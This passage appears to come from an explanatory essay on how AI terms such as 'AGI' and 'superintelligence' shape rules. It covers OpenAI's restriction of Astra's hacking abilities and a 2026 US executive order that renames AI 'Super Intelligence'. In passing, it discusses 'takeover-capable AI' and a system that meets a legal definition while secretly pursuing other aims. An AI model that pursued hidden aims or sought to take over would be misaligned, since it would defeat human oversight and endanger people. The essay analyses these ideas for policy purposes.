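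The cryptographic findings support both sides. One mathematical discovery can put many systems at risk before any of their owners adopt AI, so harm can spread faster than businesses ordinarily change. But attackers would still have to put the discovery to use, and defenders have some time to replace the affected systems, so the amount of harm depends on which group moves faster.

### How the words reach rules

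Some rules already apply to particular abilities rather than to AGI. Two days before Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era", OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI decided to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It could apply this restriction without deciding whether Astra was AGI. Such a rule still needs a good test of the ability, and it covers only dangers that someone thought to list.

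Laws and political statements about "superintelligence" face a harder problem, because the word has begun to lose its established meaning. This is partly because AI progress is uneven, so companies can call a system superintelligent once it is far better than people at a few tasks, even if it fails at others. Some people in the risk community now use "overwhelming" superintelligence for a system so capable that humanity could not resist it. Others object that the outcome would also depend on humanity's defences, and prefer "takeover-capable AI". This term names the danger more directly, and it can apply to a system that is not far better than people in every field. Like the capability definitions, though, it doesn't specify whether the system would try to take over.

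The US government gave the word "superintelligence" a much broader meaning. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI. The order sets no date for the change and does not require agencies to alter old documents.

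That existing definition is very broad. One definition in federal law, 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under such a definition, a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. Official American usage now has one term for narrow programs like this, AGI, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

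The phrase "human-defined objectives" also describes a system that works towards aims people have given it, unlike the agent in the dangerous-agent meaning. A system that can do this would still meet the definition if it secretly pursued other aims, so the definition doesn't exclude a dangerous agent, but it doesn't distinguish one from an ordinary product either.

The order told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but existing legal definitions remain in force for now, so organisations must deal with both terms, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, which made it due on 28 November.

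Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December. Trump defended the new term by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super," but added that it might sometimes be "too super". In the same article, an executive defines superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, uses the word in roughly this older sense when he warns that superintelligence is coming soon and urges leaders not to hand society over to AI.

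Toner had suggested "superintelligence" as a replacement for "AGI" partly because current systems were still far from it. The executive order removed that advantage, at least within the US government, without any change in what AI could do. The ban proposed in October 2025 would apply to machines that outperform all humans at nearly everything, but a reader who applied the federal definition could think it also covered existing software such as spam filters.
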